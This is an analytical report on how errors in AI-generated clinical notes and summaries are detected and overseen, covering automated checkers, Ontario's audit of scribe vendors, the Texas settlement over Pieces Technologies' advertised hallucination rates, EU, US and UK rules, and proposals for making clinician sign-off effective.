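Results could be quite different on real products. The team ran both methods, with the same thresholds, on 261 notes from its census of commercial scribes. The pipeline flagged 51.7% of the notes with a confirmed omission and 22.4% of those the census had cleared. The single prompt flagged 85.1% and 44.2%. At those rates, the single prompt would flag about 480 of every 1,000 notes, and roughly 400 of those flags would be false alarms. That figure is probably too high, because some of the flagged notes would have real omissions that didn't meet the census's strict standard. Still, a hospital can't expect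 the published thresholds to produce the published results, and it has to set its own using notes that its clinicians have checked. When the team did something similar with the census findings, the single prompt caught 32.2% of the omissions with 5.2% false alarms.

### Checking a hospital summary against the record

Software that checks a summary of a hospital stay has to search the whole patient record. *VeriFact* (Chung, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2025) describes a checker that splits a summary into statements and searches the record for up to 50 facts relevant to each one. An LLM judge then labels each statement as supported, not supported or not addressed by the record.

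According to one summary, a man with an infected bile duct had needed a breathing tube because of worsening septic shock. The nursing notes showed that he had needed it for a procedure. VeriFact labeled the statement as not supported and cited this discrepancy. A doctor who had not treated the patient would probably have accepted the summary's explanation, because patients in septic shock often need a breathing tube.

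The researchers tested VeriFact on 13,290 statements from summaries of 100 patients' stays, written by either an LLM or a clinician. Three clinicians from a group of 25 labeled each statement, and the group spent 1,618 hours on the work. At best, VeriFact matched the clinicians' combined verdict on 92.7% of the sentences in LLM-written summaries. Individual clinicians agreed with one another on 84.7% of these sentences, and on 88.5% when the researchers split the text into smaller claims.

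Chung and colleagues suggest that VeriFact therefore exceeds the average clinician at this task. The comparison favors the software. A combined verdict evens out individual mistakes, so a single clinician would also agree with it more often than with another clinician. A high agreement rate is also easy to reach when most statements are true. In the summary of the man with the infected bile duct, VeriFact labeled 27 of 30 statements as supported. If those labels were right, a checker that approved everything would have been correct 90% of the time.

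Reviewers need to find unsupported statements, but the clinicians disagreed about which statements were unsupported. For sentences in LLM-written summaries that at least one of the three clinicians labeled as not supported, agreement fell to 31.4%. Agreement in this group is bound to be low because the group excludes every sentence that all three considered supported. Even so, nobody can expect software to be very accurate on statements that experts disagree about this much.

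VeriFact, like links from a summary to the record, can't reveal a test result that the summary leaves out. It also treats the record as true, so in the invented cancer case it could label the unfounded "possible local recurrence" as supported by the signed note.

Like the omission pipeline, *MedFactEval* starts from the facts a summary should contain, but clinicians list the key facts of each hospital stay. Several LLMs then vote on whether the summary includes them. In *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* (2025), chance-corrected agreement between the LLMs' votes and those of seven physicians was 0.81 out of 1, statistically no worse than a single expert's. LLMs thus seem able to confirm that a named fact is present. In everyday use, someone would still have to name the facts for each patient, which takes much of the knowledge needed to write the summary.

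### When the software also corrects the text

Some systems correct the errors they find before anyone reads the answer. *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* (Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid, 2026) tested one on 160 questions about heart disease. GPT-5.4 answered each question from memory. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, split the answer into claims and compared them with passages from European guidelines. If it flagged a claim, GPT-5.4 rewrote it, in up to three rounds. The experiment used four ways of searching the guidelines and ran each three times, producing 1,920 final answers.

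The researchers examined all 606 objections from the first round. Only 284 (47%) concerned real hallucinations. In 235 cases, the objection was wrong because the claim agreed with the guideline. The other 87 claims were correct according to another source or followed another version of the guideline.

After the corrections, 32 of the 1,920 answers (1.7%) still contained a known error. Masimov and colleagues describe this as a roughly tenfold reduction, but they are comparing whole answers with 284 hallucinations, which are individual claims and include many repeats of 59 distinct mistakes. The count of 32 also leaves out any errors that the checking model no longer flagged at the end.

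To estimate how many errors that model had missed, a doctor reviewed 100 claims it had accepted and found five wrong. After adjusting for how they had chosen the sample, the researchers estimated that 3.2% of all accepted claims were wrong, or about 450 claims, with a plausible range of 95 to 963. The system may therefore have accepted more wrong claims than it caught. All five errors were small changes that a reader would be unlikely to notice, such as a heart rate threshold of 175 beats per minute where the guideline gives 170.

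Correction also created errors. Of the 49 wrong claims in the final answers that the checking model still disputed, 17 came from the rewriting. If the checking model objects to a correct claim, the rewriting model has to change something that was right. A clinician who sees only the final answer can't tell this happened. If the software showed her the objection instead, she could reject it, but in this experiment she would have had to reject more than half of the objections.

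A single run of the check found at most 41% of the 59 distinct mistakes, while three runs together found between 71% and 80%. The researchers also had GPT-5.4 review 300 accepted claims, and it disputed 11. The doctor found that three of the 11 disputed claims were wrong, compared with two of 89 claims that both models had accepted. These numbers are small, but they suggest that a clinician with time to check only a few claims should start with those on which two models disagree.

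### Shared blind spots

A second model's opinion isn't fully independent, because developers train LLMs on similar text. The model that checks an answer may therefore accept the mistakes of the model that wrote it. In the cardiology experiment, GPT-5.4 upheld 113 of GPT-4.1-mini's 235 wrong objections.

In *CLExEval*, Ajmal M., Roy and colleagues (2026) tested language models as judges on 142 outputs about rare diseases that physicians had given failing scores. Although the judges were given the full case, the scoring rules and the correct diagnosis, GPT-4o-mini passed 47.9% of the outputs, two other general models passed 56.7% and 88.7%, and the medical model HuatuoGPT-o1 passed all 138 that it scored validly. In one case, the judges gave full marks for diagnosis to an output that placed a newborn's blockage in the small intestine, even though the model that wrote it had considered the correct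 diagnosis, a blockage at the stomach outlet.

HuatuoGPT-o1 had also written some of the outputs, and it tended to favor its own. A hospital should therefore be cautious about using the same model to write a note and to check it. All four judges were small or old, so current models would probably do better. The experiment included only failed outputs, so it can't show how often the judges would have rejected good ones.

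Some checks don't need a language model. Sigloch and Benzmüller (2026), in *Neuro-Symbolic Verification of LLM Outputs for Data-Sensitive Domains*, used fixed rules to compare the dates, identifiers and numbers in reports on damaged medical devices with the source data. Their system detected more than 83% of the hallucinations in these details and 72% of invented statements in free text, where it had to compare meanings. The reports were not clinical notes, but a similar rule could compare the doses in a draft with the prescription list, without a language model's bias towards plausible text.

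### Clinicians working with the flags

The experiments on omissions, hospital summaries and cardiology answers measured what the software found but didn't test how clinicians used those findings. The closest test with clinicians is the trial in which adding a traffic light and a benchmark figure to ChatGPT's diagnostic advice improved physicians' scores. Penda's warnings in Nairobi also reduced errors, but they concerned clinicians' own decisions rather than a model's output.

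These results suggest that flags can direct attention to errors. A missing flag may also draw attention away from an error, as false "normal" results seemed to do in the X-ray experiment.

Suppose a clinician checking the 1,000 notes without the pipeline finds 30 of the 100 omissions, about the rate at which physicians caught them in the simulated patient messages, and misses 70. With the pipeline, she corrects the 25 omissions it identifies. If she still finds 30% of the other 75, about 53 remain. But if she skims the unflagged notes and finds only 5% of those 75, about 71 remain, one more than without the pipeline. She would probably also miss more wrong doses and invented findings in those notes, errors the pipeline is not designed to catch.

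## What auditors and laws ask of the reviewer

Even when software checks a draft first, a clinician signs the final version and is responsible for it. Public authorities have begun to examine how well that signature protects patients, and some have made rules about it. One of the most detailed examinations comes from Ontario, Canada.

### Ontario's test of 20 scribes

The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) partly covers how the province chose AI scribes. Supply Ontario, the provincial procurement agency, approved 20 vendors through a competition. Since April 2025, family doctors, nurse practitioners, therapists and other health professionals have been able to buy scribes from these vendors.

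As part of the competition, Supply Ontario sent every vendor the same two recordings of simulated conversations between a patient and a health professional. The vendors ran the recordings through their software and sent back the notes. Medical professionals from two provincial health organizations then assessed whether the notes were accurate and complete. The auditors later reviewed these evaluators' comments and counted how many approved vendors had each kind of problem in their notes.

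| Problem in the notes | Vendors, of 20 |
|---|---|
| Missed key details about the patient's mental health in at least one note | 17 |
| Missed such details in both notes | 6 |
| Recorded a different drug from the one prescribed | 12 |
| Invented information | 9 |

Every approved vendor had at least one of these problems. Some notes included a referral for therapy or a blood test that nobody had mentioned. Others stated that the clinician had found no masses, or that the patient was anxious, although neither subject came up in the recordings.

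Omissions were again the most widespread problem. If 17 vendors missed mental health details in at least one of their two notes, and six of them did so in both, then 23 of the 40 notes had such an omission. But the chart in the audit report shows only the six vendors, which makes incomplete information look like the rarest of the three problems. As with the census of scribe notes, the type of error that seems most common depends on how errors are counted.

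These figures are not error rates, because a vendor with one invented phrase counts the same as a vendor with ten. Two notes per vendor are also far too few to rank the products. The counts combine errors of very different significance. A false "no masses found" could stop the next doctor from looking for a tumor, but the doctor who held the conversation could delete an unwanted referral.

The test may have made the products look better than they were. The vendors produced the notes on their own premises and signed a statement that they had not edited them. Because an LLM can write a different note each time, a vendor could have processed a recording ten times and submitted the best note without editing it. The auditors warn that this could have happened but don't accuse any vendor of doing it.

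### What accuracy was worth in the competition

The accuracy of the notes counted for 20 of the 530 available points, or 4%, and the approved vendors averaged 12 of those 20. A vendor's presence in Ontario, such as a local headquarters, counted for 159 points, or 30%.

A vendor needed 371 points in total to win approval, with no minimum in any category. A vendor that scored zero for accuracy, system security and bias controls could still have collected 437 points and been approved.

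The Auditor General of Ontario recommends giving these criteria more weight and setting minimum scores for them. Supply Ontario accepted the minimum scores but rejected the extra weight, arguing that vendors also had to meet mandatory requirements before scoring began. But the vendors themselves confirmed that they met those requirements. In Healthy Debate's *If AI scribes were the test run, Supply Ontario has lessons*, doctors who use scribes call this reliance on unverified vendor information a more significant finding than the hallucinations. This is reasonable, because a doctor can correct an invented sentence but cannot test 20 products herself.

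OntarioMD, one of the two organizations that supplied evaluators, had issued guidelines telling doctors to check the generated notes. The audit also found that the software did not require doctors to confirm that they had done so. The auditors recommend that vendors add a compulsory confirmation. Supply Ontario has agreed to find out whether this is feasible in future competitions.

A confirmation button would clarify who is responsible and might remind a hurried doctor to read the note, but it would record only the doctor's claim to have checked it. In the study of dictated notes, physicians signed 16 notes that still contained the transcriptionists' question marks, and they could have clicked a confirmation button on those notes too.

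The auditors also want live demonstrations and evidence that vendors have tested for bias, for example against patients with accents that the software misunderstands. Supply Ontario agreed to require the bias results and to consider the demonstrations.

Stephen Crawford, the responsible minister, replied that the errors occurred while the province was reviewing the scribes. According to Canadian HR Reporter's *AI systems for Ontario doctors hallucinate*, he told journalists that this was "not actually in operational use with doctors". He is right that the audit did not examine notes about real patients, so it is not evidence that anyone was harmed. But all 20 products passed the review, and doctors could then buy them. The vendors may have improved their software since, but neither his reply nor the audit shows how often the current versions make such errors.

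### One severe error per 100,000 of what?

The evaluators in Ontario had notes to read, but a hospital may have only an error rate from the vendor's advertising. Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells software that drafts summaries of hospital patients' condition and treatment. Healthcare Dive reports that the company advertised fewer than one "severe" hallucination in 100,000 and a rate below 0.001% for "critical" ones. Both limits equal one in 100,000, so the two labels either mean the same thing or describe two grades of error that happen to have the same limit.

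In 2024, Texas Attorney General Ken Paxton announced a settlement with the company. He had concluded that the figures were "likely inaccurate" and may have deceived hospitals about the product's safety. At least four major Texas hospitals were using it.

A rate of one in 100,000 means little until the reader knows what the company counted. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, Pieces had generated more than 5.4 million summaries. Suppose that each had 20 sentences and 200 words, which are invented lengths. The same advertised limit would then allow very different numbers of severe hallucinations:

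| If the rate is per | Total | Severe hallucinations allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | 5.4 million | 54 |
| Sentence | 108 million | 1,080 |
| Word | 1.08 billion | 10,800 |

In the last case, about one summary in 500 could contain a severe hallucination, so a ward that produced 20 summaries a day would see such an error roughly every 25 days.

The definition of "severe" matters even more. In the GPT-4 experiments on visit notes, doctors graded a hallucination as major if it could change diagnosis or management, and they found about 650 of these per 100,000 sentences. That rate comes from different documents and an older model, so it is not evidence about Pieces. But a company that counted only errors likely to kill the patient would report a much lower rate for the same text than one that used the doctors' definition.

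A hallucination rate also doesn't count omissions, so software that never hallucinates could still leave a stroke alert out of a summary. In the comparison of discharge summaries for 100 hospital stays, 10 of the 11 errors that could have caused permanent harm were omissions.

A rate this low is also very hard to demonstrate. If reviewers check n items and find no severe error, the true rate could still plausibly be as high as 3/n. To support a claim of less than one in 100,000, they would need to check about 300,000 items and find no severe errors. In the VeriFact study, clinicians spent 1,618 hours labeling 13,290 statements, with three clinicians per statement. At that pace, 300,000 statements would take about 36,500 hours. A company could instead rely on an automated checker or user complaints, but its rate would then leave out any errors that the checker or users missed.

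Pieces denies any wrongdoing. It told the HIPAA Journal that it had stated its hallucination rate accurately and that the Attorney General's press release misrepresented the agreement. The agreement is an assurance of voluntary compliance, and the company says it involved no financial settlement. No court tested the allegation. Pieces may have counted correctly by its own definition and still given hospitals the wrong impression, because they had a broader definition in mind.

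The agreement requires Pieces to disclose clearly how it defines the metrics in its advertising, according to Manatt's *Texas Attorney General Settles Deceptive Marketing Allegations Against Health Care AI Company*. Another law firm's summary, Kelley Drye's *The Eyes of Texas are on AI*, says the company can instead have an outside auditor substantiate its claims. Either would help a hospital interpret the number, but a company could define severity narrowly, ignore omissions and still comply by disclosing both choices.

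The agreement lasts five years, but the Attorney General can cancel it after one year if the company asks. There seems to be no public report that it has been cancelled or that Texas has taken further action against Pieces. The case rested on ordinary consumer protection law, which covers what a company tells its customers and does not regulate how a doctor reviews a summary.

### Europe: a reviewer who can overrule the system

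The World Health Organization, which published guidance on large generative models in health in 2024, says that humans should remain in control of medical decisions. Its guidance is advice to governments and companies, but the European Union has made a similar principle law in the AI Act, whose Article 14 concerns human oversight.

According to *Oversight asymmetry in AI-assisted clinical documentation* (Atiku, Olakotan and colleagues, 2026), Article 14 requires the people who oversee a high-risk system to understand what it can and cannot do, stay alert to automation bias and be able to interpret its output. Where appropriate, they must also be able to disregard the output, override it or interrupt the system. Mukundan and colleagues report that neighboring articles require risk management, testing, accuracy and information for the organizations that use the system.

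All of this applies only to high-risk systems. A medical tool is high-risk if it is a medical device that an independent certifier, called a notified body, has to assess under EU device law. An X-ray report generator or a sepsis alarm that needs such an assessment is therefore high-risk. Writing clinical text is not enough to make a tool high-risk, so a scribe that only drafts notes will often fall outside the category.

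The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that an amending law has postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, and August 2, 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU laws already regulate, such as medical devices.

Article 14 is more demanding than a rule that someone must sign, because it concerns what the reviewer is able to do. But evidence from physicians suggests that knowing about automation bias is not enough. In the Pakistan trial, flawed advice misled physicians who had received 20 hours of training on LLMs. A hospital could meet its duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias and still have reviewers who miss most errors.

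### The United States: a basis the clinician can review

American law exempts some decision support software from medical device regulation if the clinician can check it. The exemption comes from a 2016 statute, the 21st Century Cures Act, which removed such software from the definition of a medical device. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), issued in final form in January, explains how the agency applies the exemption. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) distinguishes "non-device" software, which meets the statute's conditions and is exempt from device regulation, from "device" software, which the FDA regulates.

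To be exempt, software must not analyze medical images, so report generators for chest X-rays don't qualify. It must work with medical information and support a health care professional's decisions. The last condition, the important one for oversight, is that the software must enable the professional to "independently review the basis" of its recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them (quoted in Faegre Drinker, 2026).

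According to the law firm Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that the software or its labeling state the intended use, the patient population and the required inputs, and describe in plain language how the developers built and validated the algorithm. These recommendations suit a predictive system fairly well, because a company could list the items that go into a sepsis score, and a doctor could look up the patient's values for each.

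It helps less with an LLM's answer. An account of how the developers trained and tested the model would be the same for every patient, so a doctor could not learn from it that the woman with the bladder infection has kidneys too weak for nitrofurantoin. The condition also covers only recommendations that the software presents, so the doctor would have no basis to review for the urine culture that the answer left out.

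Use in time-critical decisions can also count against an exemption. Covington's *5 key takeaways from FDA's revised clinical decision support (CDS) software guidance* (2026) explains that, in the FDA's view, clinicians making such decisions may be unable to independently review the basis for the software's recommendations. This is sensible because review takes time, and a sepsis alarm is an obvious candidate. But the FDA has not defined "time-critical", and with a tool that answers any question, nobody knows in advance which questions will be urgent. The message about a child's upset stomach looked routine to many of the physicians who approved the draft reply, but the child needed to go to hospital.

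The 2026 guidance is also more permissive about software that gives a single recommendation. ArentFox Schiff's *FDA Issues Updated Guidance on Low-Risk General Wellness Devices* reports that the FDA will not enforce device rules against such software if only one recommendation is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. This spares companies from inventing alternatives, but it may also make anchoring more likely, because a doctor who sees only one option can accept it without comparing it to others.

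Covington lists AI among the subjects that the FDA's guidance on clinical decision support does not address. The Wireless-Life Sciences Alliance's *FDA CDS Guidance* (2026) presents the omission as a deliberate choice to judge statistical models, fixed rules and generative AI by the same test. Under either reading, generative software has no test of its own. That could change, since Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* mentions an FDA request for public comment on generative AI.

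The status of AI scribes is less clear. A scribe that only records what was said makes no recommendation, so the guidance on decision support mostly doesn't apply to it. If the scribe also suggests a diagnosis or a test, the conditions for decision support apply to that feature. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* claims that American regulators decided not to classify scribes as medical devices, but it doesn't identify any such decision and may be confusing the United States with the United Kingdom.

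### Britain: rules that assume the clinician will check

On July 29, 2026, the UK's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) published guidance on which AI scribes are medical devices. *Ambient voice technology-enabled products* (2026) gives nine examples. Products that only transcribe a consultation, summarize it, suggest billing or diagnostic codes for terms someone mentioned, or draft a letter or discharge summary are not devices. Products that suggest diagnoses or treatments are devices, and so is one that orders tests on its own.

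Whether a product counts as a medical device depends on the manufacturer's stated purpose. Two of the examples are scribes with identical functions, but the second is a device because its manufacturer claims that it "guides diagnosis and treatment planning". A disclaimer doesn't exempt a product if its manufacturer makes medical claims elsewhere.

The MHRA calls hallucination a well-known hazard and expects manufacturers to reduce it through design before they resort to warnings. But an unintended output does not in itself give a product a new purpose. If an AI scribe in Britain invented a referral, as some did in Ontario's test, the error would not make it a medical device, because only the manufacturer's intentions and claims could do that.

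In all five examples of products that are not devices, a clinician reviews the output. Safety therefore depends heavily on that review, and the guidance leaves others to ensure that these products are used safely. BMJ Group's *AI scribes* reports that the decision dismayed doctors and patient advocates, who object that it relies on doctors to judge the accuracy of products they have not been trained to assess.

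It also reversed an earlier policy. The Royal College of Physicians' *RCP expresses concern over MHRA decision* notes that suppliers previously had to register as makers of Class I medical devices, the lowest-risk class, to join the National Health Service's list of scribe suppliers. Ontario's auditors had cited this requirement as an example the province could learn from. They may have overestimated it. Outside certification starts only at the next class up, so a Class I registration did not mean that anyone independent had measured the product's errors.

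On the day of the MHRA's decision, its chief executive and a director of NHS England wrote to hospital leaders. Their letter, *Medical device regulation for ambient voice technology products* (NHS England, 2026), makes users responsible for "reviewing, validating and approving" the technology's output before anyone relies on it for patient care. Boards must make sure that staff receive training, that the organization considers automation bias, and that contracts allow it to check performance when a vendor updates its model.

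NHS England's *Guidance on the use of AI-enabled ambient scribing products* tells organizations to appoint a clinical safety officer, keep a hazard log, and ask suppliers for their error and omission rates. Organizations must also audit clinical notes continually, using data they collect and analyze independently of the manufacturer. NHS England's supplier list offers little assurance, because suppliers certify themselves and NHS England checks only that their submissions are complete.

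The continuing audits could be the most useful requirement in any of these rules. By comparing the recording, the draft and the signed note, auditors could count the errors clinicians removed and the errors they missed. NHS England advises buyers to ask how long the supplier keeps the audio and the transcript. An audit that starts after the supplier has deleted both can judge only whether the signed note seems plausible.

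### Errors that patients noticed

Two weeks before the MHRA's decision, Healthwatch England, the country's official patient watchdog, published evidence that clinicians miss some errors. Its report *What does the public think about AI scribe use in healthcare?* (2026) combines a poll of 4,039 adults with 44 accounts from people who chose to share their experiences. Several of these people had found errors that a health professional had overlooked. One of them, also a health professional, noticed a wrong diagnosis in a summary. The clinic eventually corrected it and called it a typing error.

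The cases drew wider attention at the end of August, when the Guardian reported them. The Next Web's *AI scribes are getting drug names and diagnoses wrong in NHS records* recounts four:

- A test result read "null demyelination", meaning no damage to the insulation around the nerves. The scribe dropped "null", and the patient learned that they had a condition associated with multiple sclerosis.
- A scribe replaced a prescribed drug with another that had a similar name.
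- A summary left out a consultant's instruction to request a repeat prescription for migraine medication.
- A note recorded that the doctor had told the patient to continue taking Prozac, an antidepressant. The doctor had neither prescribed nor discussed it.

The Next Web comments that nobody in these cases was misled by a hallucinated fact. That fits the first two cases, in which the scribe altered something real, but the advice about Prozac is plainly a hallucination, and the migraine case is an omission.

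Forty-four self-selected accounts show that errors can get past the clinician who should have caught them and reach patients. The accounts can't provide an error rate, and Healthwatch England acknowledges that nobody yet knows whether AI scribes make more or fewer mistakes than clinicians writing their own notes.

Patients can review some claims well because they were at the consultation. They know whether anyone mentioned Prozac, for example, but are less likely to recognize that a word is missing from a test result. They also have to know there is something to check, and nearly 90% of the respondents who had an appointment in the past year were not aware of a scribe being used. Either the clinicians weren't using one or they hadn't told the patient.

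In the poll, 69% said they would be more comfortable with scribes if the health professional clearly committed to checking the text for accuracy. Healthwatch England wants regulators to set consistent standards for this check, including how clinicians should do it. The letter to hospital leaders requires review but does not specify whether a clinician should compare the note with the transcript or just read it through.

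### Grading errors and testing the review

The European, American and British rules all depend on a human reviewer, but they differ in how much they take account of generated text.

| | Separate treatment of generative systems | Grading of errors by significance | Test that review works |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 14 | No, the duty depends on whether the system is high-risk | No, though the Act requires risk management for the whole system | No, reviewers need certain abilities |
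| FDA guidance on decision support | No | No, though the urgency of the decision matters | No, the software has to make review possible |
| MHRA guidance on scribes | Partly, it names hallucination as a hazard but classifies products by purpose | No, it classifies products | No, it assumes review |
| NHS England guidance on scribes | Yes, it covers generative scribes | Partly, through the hazard log | No, though audits of notes could reveal missed errors |

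Most of these rules don't depend on the technology, which is reasonable. A wrong recommendation can harm a patient whether a regression model or an LLM produced it, and a law written around one kind of model would soon be out of date. The drawback is that the rules treat review as a single activity, although checking a generated note is a much larger task than checking an alert.

These measures are weakest on grading errors by clinical significance. NHS England's hazard log comes closest to requiring it, since an organization that keeps one has to consider what each kind of error could do to a patient. But the log lists hazards in advance, such as "wrong drug recorded", and doesn't require anyone to grade the errors found in actual notes. The Texas agreement is the only one of these measures that deals with the meaning of "severe", and it applies to one company's advertising.

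None of the rules requires a hospital to measure what share of errors its reviewers catch, although all of them rely on those reviewers. A regulator would not accept a manufacturer's word for the equivalent figure, the sensitivity of a sepsis alarm. Even a small test of reviewers can be informative. One with 20 physicians and four planted errors was enough to show that most of the physicians would send dangerous replies.

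The rules also give the least support to the reviewers who need it most. A radiologist can check a drafted report against the image, and the software that drafts it is likely to be a regulated device. A doctor who signs a generated discharge summary, however, may never have met the patient. The MHRA does not count the software that writes such summaries as a medical device, the EU's oversight duty usually will not cover it, and a summary without recommendations falls largely outside the FDA's guidance on decision support.

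## Proposals for a different kind of oversight

Most rules rely on clinicians to catch an AI system's errors, and several groups of critics think this asks too much of them. *Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon et al., 2026) describes an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst, which an AI tool flags as highly suspicious for cancer. If she accepts the result, the patient may have needless and possibly harmful treatment. If she overrides it, she has to justify skipping the biopsy and may be liable for a delayed diagnosis if the tool is right.

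The endocrinologist can see the cyst and has only one claim to judge, whereas a doctor who signs a generated discharge summary is responsible for dozens of claims about events she may not have witnessed. In *Clinicians risk becoming ‘liability sinks’ for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn that clinicians could be held legally liable for errors over which they have limited control.

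*Who's really in the loop?* (Abulibdeh et al., 2026) goes further and describes human review as symbolic reassurance more than real protection. Two of its reasons are that clinicians work under constraints that prevent them from questioning outputs properly, and that a single reviewer can't detect some harms to particular groups of patients. For example, a doctor who corrects one note would not discover that an AI scribe makes twice as many mistakes with patients who have a certain accent.

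Critics agree more on the problem than on how to fix it. Hospitals could keep requiring sign-off and give reviewers what they need to do it well, or focus review on the most dangerous errors. They could also take over much of the checking themselves, or grade every tool by risk, whether it is predictive or generative. Hospitals could combine these proposals, but all of them would draw on the same staff time.

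### Keeping sign-off and making it possible

The least disruptive proposal keeps a clinician's approval on every output. Duke Health's *Comment* summarizes a 2026 commentary in which Davy van de Sande, Nicoleta Economou-Zavlanos and Michel van Genderen set four conditions for this approval to protect patients:

- Knowledge: the reviewer understands the system.
- Attention: she has time to assess its output.
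- Authority to decide: she may challenge what it recommends.
- Effective intervention: she can change what happens as a result.

A clinician can have the authority to intervene without being able to do so effectively. In Penda's early tests in Nairobi, clinicians were free to change their plans, but the warnings often arrived after they had explained the plan to the patient. *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI* calls for clinicians to be able to alter, suspend or reverse the consequences of a decision made with AI.

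Knowledge of the system is also of limited help. Training did not stop wrong advice from misleading the physicians in the Pakistan trial, and knowing that LLMs leave things out doesn't tell a doctor what is missing from the summary in front of her.

Atiku and colleagues build on the four conditions but look at one reviewer and one task at a time. They use the term "oversight asymmetry" when someone has to verify and correct an AI output but lacks the time, knowledge or authority to do so. To diagnose it, they compare five elements:

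1. the responsibility that the reviewer has
2. the effort that verification takes
3. her access to the records and background knowledge she needs
4. the time she has in practice
5. her authority to act on a problem, both in the document and in the system that produced it.

They don't add these elements up into a score. One shortfall is enough to make oversight inadequate if it keeps the reviewer from finding, correcting or reporting an error, and a heavy responsibility is acceptable if she has the means to meet it. A surgeon summarizing her own patient's two-day stay may have everything she needs, while a doctor who met the patient this morning and has ten minutes to check the summary of a three-week stay does not. The fifth element is easy to overlook. A doctor may be able to delete an invented examination from every note she signs but have no way to get the software fixed.

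The concept rests on an analysis of 64 public Reddit threads with 2,848 comments, and the researchers did not observe anyone using AI. Only seven threads were mainly about AI in documentation or communication. Most of the others were about hospital discharge, often of newborns. In one, a nurse described a discharge from neonatal intensive care that nurses and physicians considered unsafe. All the nurses declined to sign, but another department approved the discharge and the nurse manager completed the paperwork. AI was not involved, but the case shows how reviewers can recognize a danger and be unable to stop it.

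The threads about AI contain both complaints and praise. A clinician in a rehabilitation unit received a generated discharge summary that listed the patient's new drugs but left out the reason for an unusual combination of painkillers and whether the patient had had a seizure. The clinician reported no false statements, but would have had to reconstruct the reasoning from the record. Another clinician always checked the software's summaries and estimated that they still cut the time spent by at least half. Nobody verified who these people were or what they reported, so the study can suggest how oversight asymmetry arises but not how common it is.

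The main objection is that people may review badly even under good conditions, because their attention declines when most drafts are right. The US Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality (AHRQ) also describes the generation effect, in which people remember what they produce themselves better than what they only read. A doctor who no longer writes her own notes may therefore remember less about each visit, and she needs that memory to check the draft.

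In reply, supporters can cite the study of dictated notes, in which transcriptionists removed most of the clinically significant errors. These errors were the easier ones to find, but the transcriptionists also had the recording, and correcting the text was their job. Their results suggest that people can review text well when they have the source and enough time.

Of these conditions, giving doctors time to check costs the most. Suppose drafts save a doctor two minutes on each of 20 notes, or 40 minutes a day. If her clinic uses that time for two more 20-minute visits, she has two more notes to check and no extra time to check them. One of the Reddit contributors predicted that administrators would fill the saved time this way. Atiku and colleagues recommend measuring the work of verification before counting the savings.

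A hospital could test this proposal by planting errors in simulated summaries and giving half of the reviewers protected time and links to the record. It would compare how many errors each group caught, how long they took and how severe the missed errors were. If the reviewers with more support took twice as long and still missed half of the dangerous errors, better conditions would not be enough to make sign-off safe.

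### Checking the dangerous statements line by line

A doctor who can't verify everything could carefully check the statements where an error would be most dangerous. She would compare allergies, doses and diagnoses with the source line by line and read low-risk wording only once. There seems to be no complete published protocol for this, but *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* includes parts of the idea. It recommends that AI summaries identify their source documents, separate documented facts from interpretation and let clinicians verify high-risk items.

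The depth of review would also depend on what the reviewer can check from memory. For a few statements in an invented note, it might look like this:

| Statement in the draft | If she was at the visit | If she was not |
|---|---|---|
| No drug allergies | Compares it with the allergy list and what the patient said | Compares it with the allergy list and the admission note |
| Metformin 500 mg | Opens the prescription | Opens the prescription |
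| Diagnosis of angina | Compares it with her own conclusion | Finds the note of the doctor who made the diagnosis |
| Abdomen soft | Recalls whether she examined it | Looks for the examiner's own entry, or asks |
| Patient enjoys gardening | Reads it once | Reads it once |

Clinicians already work a little like this. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* reports that clinicians often correct details that can change the clinical meaning, such as names, doses and attributes of tests. But edits show only what clinicians noticed, so a hospital that based its list on past edits would direct its reviewers to the errors they were already finding.

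Grading whole documents by risk is simpler than grading single statements, but less reliable. *A pragmatic risk-stratified framework for using large language models in intensive care* puts drafting discharge summaries in its lowest tier, among tasks where errors are unlikely to harm patients directly and are easy to detect and reverse, though it still calls for a clinician to review the drafts. In the comparison of 100 hospital stays, however, reviewers found six errors in the generated summaries that could have caused permanent harm. An unfounded diagnosis in a summary can also be hard to reverse once other doctors have relied on it. Grading single statements avoids treating a drug dose as harmless just because it appears in a document classed as low-risk.

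In a hypothetical set of 1,000 notes, 100 contain one critical error each. Reviewers who skim every note evenly catch 60% of these errors, wherever they are. Reviewers who concentrate on a list of fields catch 90% of the errors in those fields but only 30% of the others, because they pay less attention to the rest of the note. At these rates, targeted checking catches more errors only if more than half of them are in the listed fields.

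| Where the 100 errors are | Method | Caught in listed fields | Caught elsewhere | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 in listed fields, 20 elsewhere | Skimming | 48 | 12 | 40 |
| | Targeted checking | 72 | 6 | 22 |
| 20 in listed fields, 80 elsewhere | Skimming | 12 | 48 | 40 |
| | Targeted checking | 18 | 24 | 58 |

When most errors are in the listed fields, targeted checking nearly halves the number left. When most are elsewhere, it leaves 18 more than skimming does. If p is the share of critical errors in the listed fields, the two methods perform equally well when

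0.9p + 0.3(1 − p) = 0.6

which gives p = 0.5. With these catch rates, the list has to cover more than half of the critical errors to be worth using.

Omissions can erase the advantage of even a good list. Suppose 30 of the 80 errors in the listed fields are missing facts, such as an allergy that the note leaves out. A reviewer who checks only what the note contains may catch these at the lower rate of 30%, because the note has no line for her to compare with the source. She then catches 90% of 50 errors and 30% of the other 50, a total of 60, which is the same as skimming. To keep the advantage, she has to start from the allergy list and the prescriptions and check that each item appears in the note.

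If skimming takes one minute per note and targeted checking takes two, the reviewers in the favorable case spend 1,000 more minutes to catch 18 more errors, or about 56 minutes per additional error. That may be a good use of time if the errors could kill someone. Software could reduce the time by comparing some of the listed fields automatically.

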